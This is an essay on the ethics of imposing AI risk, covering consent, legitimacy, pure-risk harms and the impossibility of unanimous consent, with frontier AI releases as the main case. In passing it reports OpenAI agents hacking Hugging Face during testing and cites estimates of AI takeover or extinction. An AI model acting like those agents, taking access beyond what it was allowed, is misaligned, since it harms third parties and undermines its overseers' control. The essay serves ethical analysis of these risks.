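# Who may impose AI risk on whom: consent, democratic authority and fair distribution

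## The question and the terms it needs

The ethics of risk imposition is the part of moral and political philosophy that asks when one person may expose another to a chance of harm. Artificial intelligence (AI) is an unusually large case. A handful of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, say openly that their technology might one day cause a catastrophe, and the people who would suffer from it include billions who have no part in making it. Philosophers and lawyers have several ideas about what could make imposing this risk permissible. The people exposed might consent or expect to gain on balance, the developer might be able to justify the risk to each of them or compensate them, or a democratic body might decide on everyone's behalf.

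### A taxi and a bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with an imagined taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge over a canal ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try to jump it. A successful jump would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car, so you say no.

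Häggström compares this with the position of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Altman also hoped for a useful result, at some risk of a far worse one. But the taxi passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable probability of catastrophe for a new AI model. The stakes are also larger, since the possible benefit is a product that helps many millions of people rather than five minutes saved, and the possible loss is eight billion lives rather than four. The driver also asks the passengers first, while Altman, according to Häggström, has asked very few or perhaps none of the people whose lives are at risk.

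Häggström thinks these differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. It is easy to accept that the missing permission does so. This is harder to accept for the missing odds, because the unknown danger could be negligible or large. Unknown odds count against release only if the developer has to show that the danger is small, as Häggström believes. The larger stakes can also support either release or restraint, since the possible benefits have grown along with the possible losses.

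### Risk, uncertainty and imposition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings of "risk": an unwanted event that may or may not happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, its probability multiplied by its severity, and the situation of someone who decides with known probabilities. Many risk analysts use the product of probability and severity. By that measure the taxi jump, a 1% chance of four deaths, comes to 0.04 expected deaths, and so does a one-in-200-billion chance of killing eight billion people. The product alone is not enough to judge whether either act is permissible. The ordinary meaning, a chance of harm, is more useful here because it leaves open how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and who would suffer it.

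Decision theorists also say that a person decides under risk when the relevant probabilities are available, and under uncertainty when they are missing or only partly known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that almost every decision outside games with dice and coins falls under uncertainty, and that treating it as a case of known odds is a simplification. This simplification does little harm for a machine part with a long record of failures, but it is much less reliable for a new type of part. An AI system more capable than any before it has no record at all, so what people call AI risk is, strictly, uncertainty.

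A risk imposition is an act that raises the chance of harm to someone other than the person who acts. A driver who jumps the bridge in an empty car, with nobody below, takes a risk but does not impose one. A driver with willing passengers imposes a risk that they accept, as a surgeon does with a consenting patient. If the passengers are asleep, the driver imposes a risk that they have not accepted. The probability of a crash is 1% in each case, so probabilities and outcomes alone are not enough to distinguish these acts. An exposed person is anyone whose chance of harm the act raises, including a sleeping passenger who reaches the far bank unharmed.

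A risk is catastrophic if it could cause harm on the scale of very many deaths or the collapse of basic institutions, and existential if it could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war illustrates the difference. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports that a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ruled out extinction by nuclear weapons because there are too few usable warheads, though there are enough to kill hundreds of millions of people and perhaps billions. An outcome can also be existential even if many people survive it, for instance if AI systems took permanent control of the world.

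Every imposition involves someone who acts, someone who is exposed and someone who gains, who may be the same person or different people. The taxi driver is all three. The passengers are exposed and would gain five minutes. The crew of the ship below might have a car land on them and would gain nothing. An AI developer's staff act, hope to gain, and would die with everybody else in an extinction. A farmer who never uses a chatbot is also exposed, and may gain if AI leads to new medicines or cheaper goods. People can also leave one role and stay in another. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his shares in the company were due to vest. He no longer acts or stands to gain from those shares, but he is as exposed as before.

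### Justification, legitimacy and authority

Suppose that one of the taxi's passengers is bleeding badly, and that five more minutes on the road would add 20 percentage points to her chance of dying. The jump still costs 0.04 expected deaths. Waiting now costs 0.2. On these numbers the jump is a good gamble, and that is a judgement about justification: whether the risk is worth taking, given everything that speaks for and against it. (An acceptable-risk threshold, a stated level of probability and severity above which an activity may not go ahead, is one way of settling the matter in advance.)

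Legitimacy is the right of a person or body to make a decision for others, which is separate from whether the decision is good. If all the passengers, including the injured woman, understand the odds and tell the driver to wait, a driver who jumps anyway takes a good gamble without the right to take it, and landing safely does not create that right afterwards. A legitimate decision can also be bad. A bridge keeper whose job is to decide when cars may cross makes a bad decision by giving in to an impatient queue and reopening the bridge before finishing the usual checks, but the decision is still the keeper's to make. But a right to decide covers only some mistakes. A keeper who knowingly sent cars across at a 1% chance of death would have gone beyond anything the job allows.

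Authority is the power to give other people duties by making a decision. When a level-crossing keeper lowers the barrier, drivers have a duty to stop, even a driver who has correctly worked out that she could cross in time. A taxi driver has no such power over his passengers. He may choose between two ordinary routes for everyone in the car, but a passenger who dislikes the choice can ask to get out and has no duty to stay.

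The same distinctions apply to AI. A developer might prove that its next model would save far more lives than it endangers and still be unable to say who gave it the right to decide. A parliament might have every right to permit that model and still be foolish to do so. A regulator might have excellent reasons for ordering a halt to training but no authority over a company in another country.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that he is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. In an opinion column for the Indian Express, Sharma and Monalisa ask why firms that compete for capital still largely decide how fast to develop AI if the firms themselves expect consequences for all of civilisation. Both concerns would apply even if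 the companies made good decisions.

### What people inside the companies say

Coxon announced the resignation on the social network X on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed this sentence with the replies of two colleagues. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reported that the post also accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses human abilities. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's charge was that the companies'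 safety work is inadequate given the pressure around it, not that it is a sham.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, answered that Coxon was correct. Hubinger wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that this estimate was personal, and Anthropic has not adopted it. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He also wrote, in a line the radio station Gaydio quoted, that "the risk from present models is low", and said the danger lay in AI that builds smarter versions of itself. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic who was speaking personally, said that more senior employees were generally more worried.

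Other prominent figures had given similar numbers before. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* explained that this phrase covered severe misuse and the destabilising of societies as well as threats to human existence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, reprints lectures by Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who was speaking only for himself. Christiano put the odds of an AI takeover at something like 50% if companies build as fast and as easily as they can, but hoped the odds were much lower because companies will not build that way. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction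 or something similarly severe.

Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they describe different outcomes. Hubinger's is for the death of all humans within ten years, Amodei's is for a much wider class of bad outcomes, and Christiano's is for a loss of control under a condition that may not hold. None of them is a measured frequency, either. An insurer can estimate a young driver's chance of an accident by counting accidents among young drivers, but there are no past superintelligences to count. Hinton told CNN, in a remark repeated in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), that people who offer such probabilities are making "a wild guess". Christiano likewise said that no number is based on a quantitative model or a reference class. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* suggests that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory. People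 outside it understand the figure as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

Critics suspect salesmanship because both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon replies that someone who left before the shares vested gains nothing from a higher valuation. That is a fair answer for Coxon, but Hubinger and Marks still work there. Anthropic has also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but this adds little because companies routinely list every conceivable danger in such filings.

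Other experts think the danger of extinction is negligible. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on deep learning, has "zero concerns" about it. LeCun said the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 had done what they were told inside badly built test environments, and that such incidents are entirely preventable. De Agostini (2026) adds in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that LeCun, who now runs a small company, worries more about large companies shaping regulation to shut out small ones. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also dismisses extinction by 2030, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) grants that Coxon is well placed to testify to what people at the two companies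 think.

LeCun's account of the July incident may well be right, but no incident so far can settle his disagreement with Hubinger. Both think present models pose little risk, and they disagree about systems that do not exist yet. The insiders' statements do establish that some of the people carrying on with the work believe it might kill everyone. That matters morally even if they are mistaken, just as it matters if a man fires a gun at a stranger believing it might be loaded. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, still objects even though he has heard failed alarms before, including from an engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away.

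### The Trinity test

In one earlier case, a few people accepted a possible risk to everyone. In July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, prepared the Trinity test, its first nuclear explosion. Some of its physicists had wondered whether the explosion might start a chain reaction that set fire to the atmosphere and ended life on Earth. Most thought it would not. Because so much was at stake, the project assigned three of them, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, to study the question more closely.

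The three concluded that ignition was very unlikely, but they closed their report by citing the complexity of their argument and "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations", and called further work highly desirable. Häggström takes this as proof that the project went ahead with the question still open. His own reference dates the report to 1946, a year after the test, so the closing passage is weak evidence of what anyone had read in July 1945. It more strongly suggests that some doubt remained even after a bomb had exploded without igniting the atmosphere.

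Physicists now know that the Trinity test could not have ignited the atmosphere. In one sense, then, it never put the world at risk, just as a harmless snake poses no risk to a walker who fears it is poisonous. But the people who ordered the test did not know this, and they decided in secret on behalf of all humanity. They acted for an elected government at war, which gave them some claim to decide for Americans but no obvious claim to decide for anyone else.

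Häggström sees a similarity between the physicists' caveat and the technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, said that it needed further research to characterise such risks fully, and released the model. Better calculation could settle the physicists' question permanently, but OpenAI's question arises again with every new model.

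## Why exposing someone to a risk needs a justification

The Trinity test did not ignite the atmosphere, but people outside the project may still have grounds to complain that it exposed them to that risk. Philosophers examine this kind of complaint using a smaller case. In *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, Bowen (2022) imagines a woman who plays a round of Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. The gun does not fire, and the shooter, satisfied with one round, never plays again. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) discuss a version in which the housemate never learns what happened.

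Suppose someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, and pulls the trigger while aiming at a sleeping person, but the gun does not fire. The sleeper had about a 17% chance of dying, but wakes in the same health and mood as on any other morning. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called this a pure risk, a risk that does not turn into harm. Nearly everyone agrees that the shooter did something wrong, but it is much harder to say what she did to the sleeper. The answer matters for AI because it determines what complaint billions of people exposed to its risks would have if no catastrophe ever happens.

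Fear does not explain why exposing someone to a risk needs a justification. If the shooter confessed the next morning, the sleeper might buy a lock or move out, and those would be real harms, but the confession would have caused them. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, adds that people often do not know about the risks they face, and that some fears are unreasonable, so someone would have to decide which ones count.

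### If no harm comes

The simplest view is that the shooter did nothing wrong because nobody suffered. One form of utilitarianism judges every act by its actual outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a decision about whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50% chance of falling. If the people in charge don't reinforce it and it holds, they decided correctly on this view.

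Thomson herself held that what a person ought to do depends on the actual facts, including those that come out only afterwards, as Kenneth Simons explains in a book review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Bowen notes that Thomson also denied that people have a right against risk, though she saw the appeal of one. Someone who agrees with Thomson can still call the shooter reckless or cruel, but those criticisms don't give the sleeper a complaint of her own.

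Tort law, under which people sue for injuries, seems to support Thomson. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, report that courts and scholars often treat actual harm as a general requirement of tort. But damages exist to compensate for a loss, and the sleeper has suffered none. Criminal law does not always require harm. Placani (2016), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, points to attempt and conspiracy, crimes that people can commit without achieving what they set out to do.

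The view that only outcomes count also fails as a guide to action. The shooter has to decide before she knows whether the next chamber is empty, so she can't use a rule that permits her to fire if it is empty. Neither can a third housemate who is deciding whether to grab the gun.

### Is the risk itself a harm?

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that the sleeper did suffer a harm. Finkelstein distinguishes an outcome-harm, which here would be the bullet wound, from a risk-harm, which a person suffers simply by being in danger. Her reasoning is that a person's life goes worse when she does not get what she wants, and people want not to be at risk. On this view, the sleeper's life went a little worse because someone put her at risk against her wishes, whether or not she knew about it.

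Bowen replies that a person's welfare depends on getting the things she wants for their own sake. Someone may want snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. If it snows and he stays at home, the snow has done him no good. Likewise, the sleeper wants to avoid the risk of being shot because she wants to avoid being shot, and she was not shot.

Adding risk-harms to outcome-harms also seems to count the same misfortune twice. Suppose Ann faces a 50% chance of an electric shock, Ben faces a 25% chance of the same shock, and both receive it. If the shock counts as a harm of 100 and each risk as its probability times 100, Ann has suffered 150 and Ben 125. That is odd, because the same thing happened to both. Finkelstein answers that the outcome-harm absorbs the risk-harm, which leaves both at 100. But then the shock itself adds only 50 to Ann's harm and 75 to Ben's, and Bowen sees no good reason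 why an identical shock should do more damage to Ben.

Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher (not the co-author of *Negligence Without Harm*), doubts that risk is a harm for a different reason. Steigleder illustrates this reason with workers who breathe in a toxin that gives about 25% of them a severe lung disease. Each worker either has the bodily traits that let the toxin cause the disease or lacks them. The 25% describes the group, and we use it because we do not know which workers have those traits. It does not change any one worker's condition. Similarly, in the bedroom case, the next chamber was already empty. Perry accepts that the shooter may have wronged the sleeper and denies only that the risk harmed her.

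Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* answers a similar argument by the philosopher Thomas Rowe. Rowe imagines a lottery machine with twenty balls that fires a gun at an unsuspecting man on a park bench if ball 13 comes out. A perfect predictor foresees that ball 13 will not come out. A guardian of the man's interests who knew this would pay nothing to remove the risk, so Rowe concludes that the risk does the man no harm.

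Stefánsson replies that if anyone can predict the draw with certainty, the man was never at risk. But if even the best-informed reasoner could only give odds, the risk is a fact about the world, like the temperature, and it can damage a person's interest in safety without her noticing. This is a good defence of the general claim that risks can be harms, but it may not show that the sleeper was harmed, because an ideally informed observer would have known that the next chamber was empty.

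Placani argues more narrowly that some risks harm people by damaging their dignity, meaning their standing as equals whom others may not treat as targets. Her main cases are risks imposed without consent and with the aim of doing harm. A man who shoots at a woman in a coma and misses has harmed her in this sense. The roulette player is a less clear case, since she may want only a thrill and hope the gun doesn't fire. She resembles the drag race organiser in another of Placani's examples, who puts obstacles on the track to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if anyone came to harm. Placani allows that reckless risks can also damage dignity but does not settle which ones do.

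Bowen objects that Placani has the explanation backwards. Roulette is disrespectful because the shooter already had a duty not to play it, so the disrespect cannot be the source of the duty. This seems right, and if it is, something else has to explain why the sleeper had a claim on her housemate.

### Lost options and unchecked power

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek focuses instead on how danger affects people's choices. He adopts Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of acceptable options. Laying a trap in a field removes a walker's option of stepping safely on that spot, even if she takes another path and never hears of the trap. Oberdiek thinks risk works the same way. If a bullet passes just beside your head, one step to the side would have killed you, so you were less free to move than you thought. According to another review in Jotwell, he holds that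 an unnoticed risk affects a person's "normative life" even if it does not affect her experience or her body.

The sleeper is a difficult case for Oberdiek because she was not choosing anything. Bowen asks which valuable option the shooter took away from her. The shooter could have ended all her future choices, but she woke up with all of them still open.

In an example from Simons that does not depend on sleep, a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. The surgeon has put him in great danger without making any of his choices less safe than the others. Oberdiek has identified something that many risks do to people, but the main objection of both the patient and the sleeper would surely be that they might die.

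Maheshwari and Nyholm begin with a case from Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 some residents slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One resident complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Companies had moved such tests to Arizona to avoid stricter safety rules in states like California, and no legal procedure required anyone to consult the residents.

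Maheshwari and Nyholm call this domination, a term from republican political philosophy. One person dominates another if she can interfere with the other's choices at will and with impunity, whether or not she ever does. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes but could stop him at any time.

This account explains part of what is wrong with the roulette. The sleeper's survival depended on her housemate's whim, and she had no chance to object. It doesn't matter that she was unaware of this, since domination is a relation between two people and not a feeling. But the housemate presumably had the same power on the nights she left the gun in a drawer, and the sleeper has a far stronger complaint about the night the housemate used it. Maheshwari and Nyholm also admit that it is wrong to play roulette with a sleeping dog, although a dog has no obvious claim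 to this kind of freedom. One of their answers is that different risks can be wrong for different reasons.

Perry's later work contains a simpler explanation. As Steigleder presents it, people have a basic interest in not suffering harm, and this interest is so important that they also have an interest in its being secure. Other people therefore have duties not to gamble with it. This explains rather little, since it comes close to saying that killing is bad and so risking a killing is bad too. But it gives the right answer for the sleeper, the woman in a coma and a baby without inventing an injury.

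### The problem of paralysis

A right against risk can easily forbid too much. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm is enough to violate someone's rights. If any chance is enough, a woman who drives through a town violates the rights of everyone who lives there, because she makes each of them very slightly more likely to die. The same goes for someone who lights a stove in a block of flats or throws a frisbee in a park. If rights forbid every risk, hardly anyone may do anything, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Steigleder adds that people also have a right, within limits, to act in ways that put others at some risk, since a general ban would destroy their freedom.

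Nozick saw that it was hard to defend the obvious repair, which is to forbid only risks above a set probability, such as one in a million. In the tradition he was writing about, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If a harm that is certain to happen can violate rights however small it is, there is no obvious reason why an uncertain harm must reach a minimum probability to do so.

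A fixed limit also gives the wrong answer in some cases. If the revolver had ten million chambers, the housemate's game would fall below the limit, but she would still be wrong to play it. An ambulance driver who creates a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian while taking a dying man to hospital exceeds the limit, but may well be acting rightly. A per-person limit also ignores how many people are exposed. If a product gives each of eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of death, the expected number of deaths is 8,000.

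Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, looks for a solution in the nature of risk rather than the nature of rights. He distinguishes risk based on probability from risk based on what is normal. If someone plays Russian roulette and the gun fires, nothing abnormal has happened, however many chambers it has. If a careful driver hits a pedestrian, we expect a special explanation, such as a failed brake. Normalcy therefore distinguishes Russian roulette from driving better than any probability does, but it is less useful for a new technology, because nobody yet knows what is normal for it.

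### A right that others can override

Another solution is to keep the right against even the smallest risk but accept that overriding it is sometimes permissible. Thomson distinguished infringing a right from violating it. Someone who uses a stranger's property without permission to save a life infringes the owner's right but, if the need is great enough, does not violate it. David McCarthy defended a right against risk in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997). If we understand this right in Thomson's way, the driver infringes the townspeople's rights but acts permissibly if she has a good enough reason.

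This also deals with the revolver with ten million chambers. Bowen notes that, on many theories, a right is stronger the more harm its holder would suffer if others ignored it. If a right is also stronger the more likely the harm is, the right against a one-in-six chance of death is very strong and the right against a one-in-ten-million chance is weak. An ordinary reason, such as getting to work, can override a weak right, but a wish to play roulette with someone else's life cannot.

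This right still places a burden of proof on the person who acts, although a critic might say that a right so easily overridden is hardly a right at all. She must have a justification, and the people she exposes to the risk may ask to hear it. The housemate therefore has to justify playing the game, which she cannot do, and the sleeper does not have to show that it injured her.

The right alone does not settle which justifications are good enough. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this the exemption problem. In 2003, he proposed that others may expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of shared risks that benefits her. Driving can meet this condition because the people a driver endangers can drive too, but the roulette cannot because the sleeper gets nothing from it. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that the system must not involve domination, so a person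 who benefits from it can still object that she had no say.

There are other ways to decide which risks are permissible. Oberdiek uses a contractualist test, which asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that permits the risk. Nozick would let a community ban some risky acts if it compensated the people whom the ban disadvantaged.

### A release that turned out harmless

Suppose a frontier developer releases an AI model that, on the evidence available to its staff, has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, and no catastrophe follows. The model may have been capable of causing one, but luckily the circumstances that would have led to it never arose, like the empty chamber in the revolver. Or the model may never have been capable of it, as in another of Rowe's cases, where a woman fires at a man on a bench with a gun she reasonably believes is loaded, but which she has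 mistakenly loaded with a blank. The staff may be unable to tell these cases apart before the release, and perhaps even afterwards.

If only outcomes matter, the developer did nothing wrong in either case, and it could cite a series of harmless releases as proof that none of them had needed a justification. Those releases are some evidence that similar models are safe, but they don't show that the developer was entitled to find this out by exposing everyone to the risk.

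Finkelstein would say that the developer harmed everyone it put at risk, though perhaps only very slightly. On Stefánsson's understanding of risk, this would not apply to a model that could never have caused a catastrophe, since the best-informed reasoner would have put the chance of one at zero. Placani's main cases do not cover the release, because the developer was not trying to cause harm.

Oberdiek judges risks by the evidence that a reasonable person would have gathered before acting, so in his view even the incapable model may have been a risk when the developer released it. But his explanation of why risk matters fits a global catastrophe poorly. A farmer cannot make herself safer by staying at home or refusing to use chatbots. She is more like the patient with the sponge than the walker near a trap. The explanation fits the self-driving cars in Chandler better, because they made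 particular streets less safe to walk down.

Domination gives people a complaint even if the model was never dangerous, because they are objecting to who made the decision. The complaint is stronger the less regulators, courts or the exposed people themselves could have stopped the developer or held it to account. More safety testing would not answer this complaint, although it might answer most of the others. Giving people a real say would answer it, but would not be enough to justify the risk, because the developer could still release something reckless.

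Some people hold that the right not to be exposed to risk can be overridden. On this view, whether the release was justified depends on the developer's reasons at the time. If those reasons were good enough to justify the risk that its evidence showed, the developer infringed people's rights without violating them. Otherwise it violated their rights, even if no harm followed.

Few of these accounts require the exposed people to know about the risk. Finkelstein's requires only that they want not to be in danger, as even a farmer who has never heard of AI presumably does. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari 2021) separates the claim that risk is itself a harm from the claim that it is wrong because of its harmful consequences for the people exposed. Knowledge matters mainly for the second claim, since people have to know about a danger before they can fear it or change their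 plans. But fear can't be the whole of the wrong, because then developers would have a duty to keep the danger secret, and Coxon and Hubinger would have done more harm by writing about it than their companies had done by creating it.

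## Individual consent and why a whole population cannot give it

If everyone exposed to AI risk had agreed to it, developers could impose it without overriding anyone's rights. In February 2026 the South African news site Daily Maverick quoted the technology critic Tristan Harris, who said that six people were deciding the future of eight billion "without their consent". Developers did not ask for that consent, but it is less clear whether they could have asked everyone, or what would have counted as agreement.

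### What consent does

According to *Consent and Normativity*, nearly all philosophers accept that one person's valid consent can make it permissible for another to do something otherwise impermissible. A surgeon who cuts open an unwilling patient commits an assault. A patient has a claim against being cut, which she waives by agreeing to the operation. The old legal maxim for this is *volenti non fit injuria*, which *The Ethics of Consent* (2020) translates as "to the one who consents no wrong is done".

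Waiving a right is different from having it overridden. An ambulance driver may still owe something to a pedestrian she hits, even if she had a good enough reason to endanger him. If he had agreed to the risk, she would not have infringed his rights. Consent can also make a poor reason for imposing a risk sufficient. A stunt performer may let a colleague drive a car at her for a film, although nobody could justify doing that to a passer-by.

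People can waive only their own claims. If all the passengers in Häggström's taxi had agreed to jump the bridge, the ship's crew below would have had just as strong a complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that consent also covers an act only under a certain description. A man who lets a doctor examine him for cancer has not agreed to let her test a new drug on him during the same visit.

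Agreeing to a risk differs from being careless about it. In the law of accidents, a defendant can sometimes escape liability because the injured person "assumed the risk". Simons (2002), in *Reflections on Assumption of Risk*, argues that this defence has a basis in consent that is hard to reduce to the victim's fault. A boxer accepts being punched and need not be careless. Someone who walks through a dangerous park at night may be careless, but she has not consented to being robbed.

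### Testing AI against the conditions

Doctors and medical researchers treat consent as valid if it is informed, voluntary and given by someone competent to decide. In research this requirement goes back to the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners. Research participants may also withdraw at any point.

**Information.** *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* says that a person has to understand what she is authorising. Advanced AI seems to fail this condition, because its developers cannot describe the risk themselves. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that the makers of a flight-booking tool can check that it never picks a departure later than the date the traveller has to arrive. But nobody can write a similar list of checks for a system that does new physics, he said, because nobody knows what it will invent.

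But ignorance does not always rule out consent. The first volunteers to take a new drug cannot know all its side effects, yet bioethicists accept their consent if the ignorance comes purely from the early stage of the research, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* discusses AI services that may start to work differently, and unpredictably, after a customer has accepted the terms. It points out that people seem able to give informed consent in other situations where they know just as little about what is coming.

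A developer could therefore meet this condition by being honest about what it does not know. One common legal standard requires doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. By that standard, Anthropic would have to tell people about Evan Hubinger's estimate and add that others think it absurd and that nobody can calculate the true figure. This honesty helps an investor, who can read the company's warning about existential risks and decide not to buy the shares, but a farmer who read the same warning would have no decision to make.

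Competence is a smaller obstacle to consent than it looks, because it requires only the ability to understand and weigh a choice, not expertise. Patients can consent to an operation without studying medicine. For people who cannot decide, such as someone with advanced dementia, doctors turn to a proxy or to instructions the patient left earlier. It is much harder to say who could be a proxy for all the world's children, or for people not yet born.

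**Voluntariness.** Most philosophers define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees. AI developers have not threatened anyone in this way. Cases in which a person has no decent alternative are more difficult. Suppose a poor man can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some people think his consent is involuntary. But a rich patient who must take an unpleasant drug or die has no decent alternative either, and her consent is surely valid. One solution is that consent fails only if the person making the offer has unfairly taken away the other options, as a robber does.

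This matters for AI because the companies reason, as Yampolskiy describes it, that any one of them that stopped would lose its place to the others. If the public accepted one developer's risk for fear of a worse developer, it would be choosing from options that the developers had together narrowed. No single company would have coerced anyone, but the public could no longer choose to have nobody build the technology.

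AI development most clearly fails the condition of consent that people can refuse or withdraw. A trial participant can leave whenever she likes, even if that spoils the study, but nobody can leave a world in which a company is building superintelligence. A chance to opt out when a model is released could also come too late. Yampolskiy notes that developers used to test a system and then decide whether to deploy it, but a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous during the test. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, which had not agreed to be part of the test, were still being tested when they did so.

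Even if every adult on Earth had read and understood an honest account of the risk, those who wanted to refuse it would have no way to do so.

### An experiment on everyone

Some critics conclude that developing advanced AI is an unethical experiment. Yampolskiy (2013) compared research on dangerous AI with human cloning and with medical and psychological experiments that the law bans or restricts because they could harm their subjects. In 2026 he made a similar comparison with research that gives viruses new abilities and advised, "Don't do that type of experiment."

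The argument from consent is that releasing a system whose behaviour nobody can predict is an experiment on the people it affects, and experiments on people require their valid consent. Those people have not given it, and perhaps cannot if the system is unpredictable enough. So the experiment is wrong, even if it turns out well.

American law strongly supports the second step. The Common Rule, which governs federally regulated research, gives potential participants a right to make an informed decision about taking part. The Petrie-Flom Center (2023), a health law centre at Harvard, explains that this protection goes beyond the rules for ordinary treatment because researchers aim to obtain information rather than to serve the participant's best interests. Participants cannot waive this protection.

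The first step is weaker, because companies release AI models mainly to sell a useful service, though they also learn from what happens. The same is true of many products. Before air bags became widespread around 1990, engineers tested them in simulated crashes with dummies of many sizes. The bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers made them safer by studying real accidents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on risk. If any release that teaches the maker something counts as an experiment on everyone it might affect, then releasing air bags required the consent of every possible passenger.

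Yampolskiy's comparison works better if it covers only releases that could severely harm people who never chose the product, in ways that cannot be corrected. An AI system that might kill everyone fits this description, but air bags do not, because engineers could correct their mistakes.

Individual consent is not always necessary. Doctors run trials of emergency treatments on unconscious patients, and governments change traffic rules in ways that affect how many people die, sometimes experimentally, without asking each road user. *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) says that researchers who study whole populations cannot get fully informed, specific consent from participants. It examines two popular remedies. Meta-consent lets people choose in advance how researchers should ask them, and dynamic consent lets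 them revise their choices over time. Both make sense for medical records, because a person can take hers out of a database.

These exceptions offer AI developers little support. Traffic rules come from a public authority that road users can usually vote out. In medicine, full consent matters more when the risk is larger, the values involved are more controversial, or the practitioner has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. All of these factors increase the need for full consent when a frontier developer is preparing to sell shares. Medical trials also go through independent safety review, so a researcher who has willing volunteers may still not be allowed to start.

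### Eight billion vetoes

A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else's, but a person who refused to be exposed to a new AI model would have to stop the model for everybody. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, calls scale one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, since a doctor typically treats one patient at a time.

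This leads to a dilemma that Sven Ove Hansson described in 2006 and that Häggström applies to AI. If every affected person has a veto, projects that affect many people become impossible, and so does much of the technological progress that made societies rich. If people have no veto, the project will expose some to risk who never agreed to it. Hansson thinks it is then wrong to speak of informed consent, because the procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

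Even if almost everyone would agree to a risk, unanimous consent is very unlikely in a large population. Suppose each of 8 billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, and they all decide independently. On average, eight people would refuse, and the chance that everyone agrees would be about 0.03% (0.999999999 raised to the power of 8 billion). For an even chance of unanimity, each person's chance of refusing would have to fall to about one in 11.5 billion.

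Some refusals are already known. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, and his veto alone would be enough to prevent unanimous consent. It therefore hardly matters that people influence one another and so do not decide independently.

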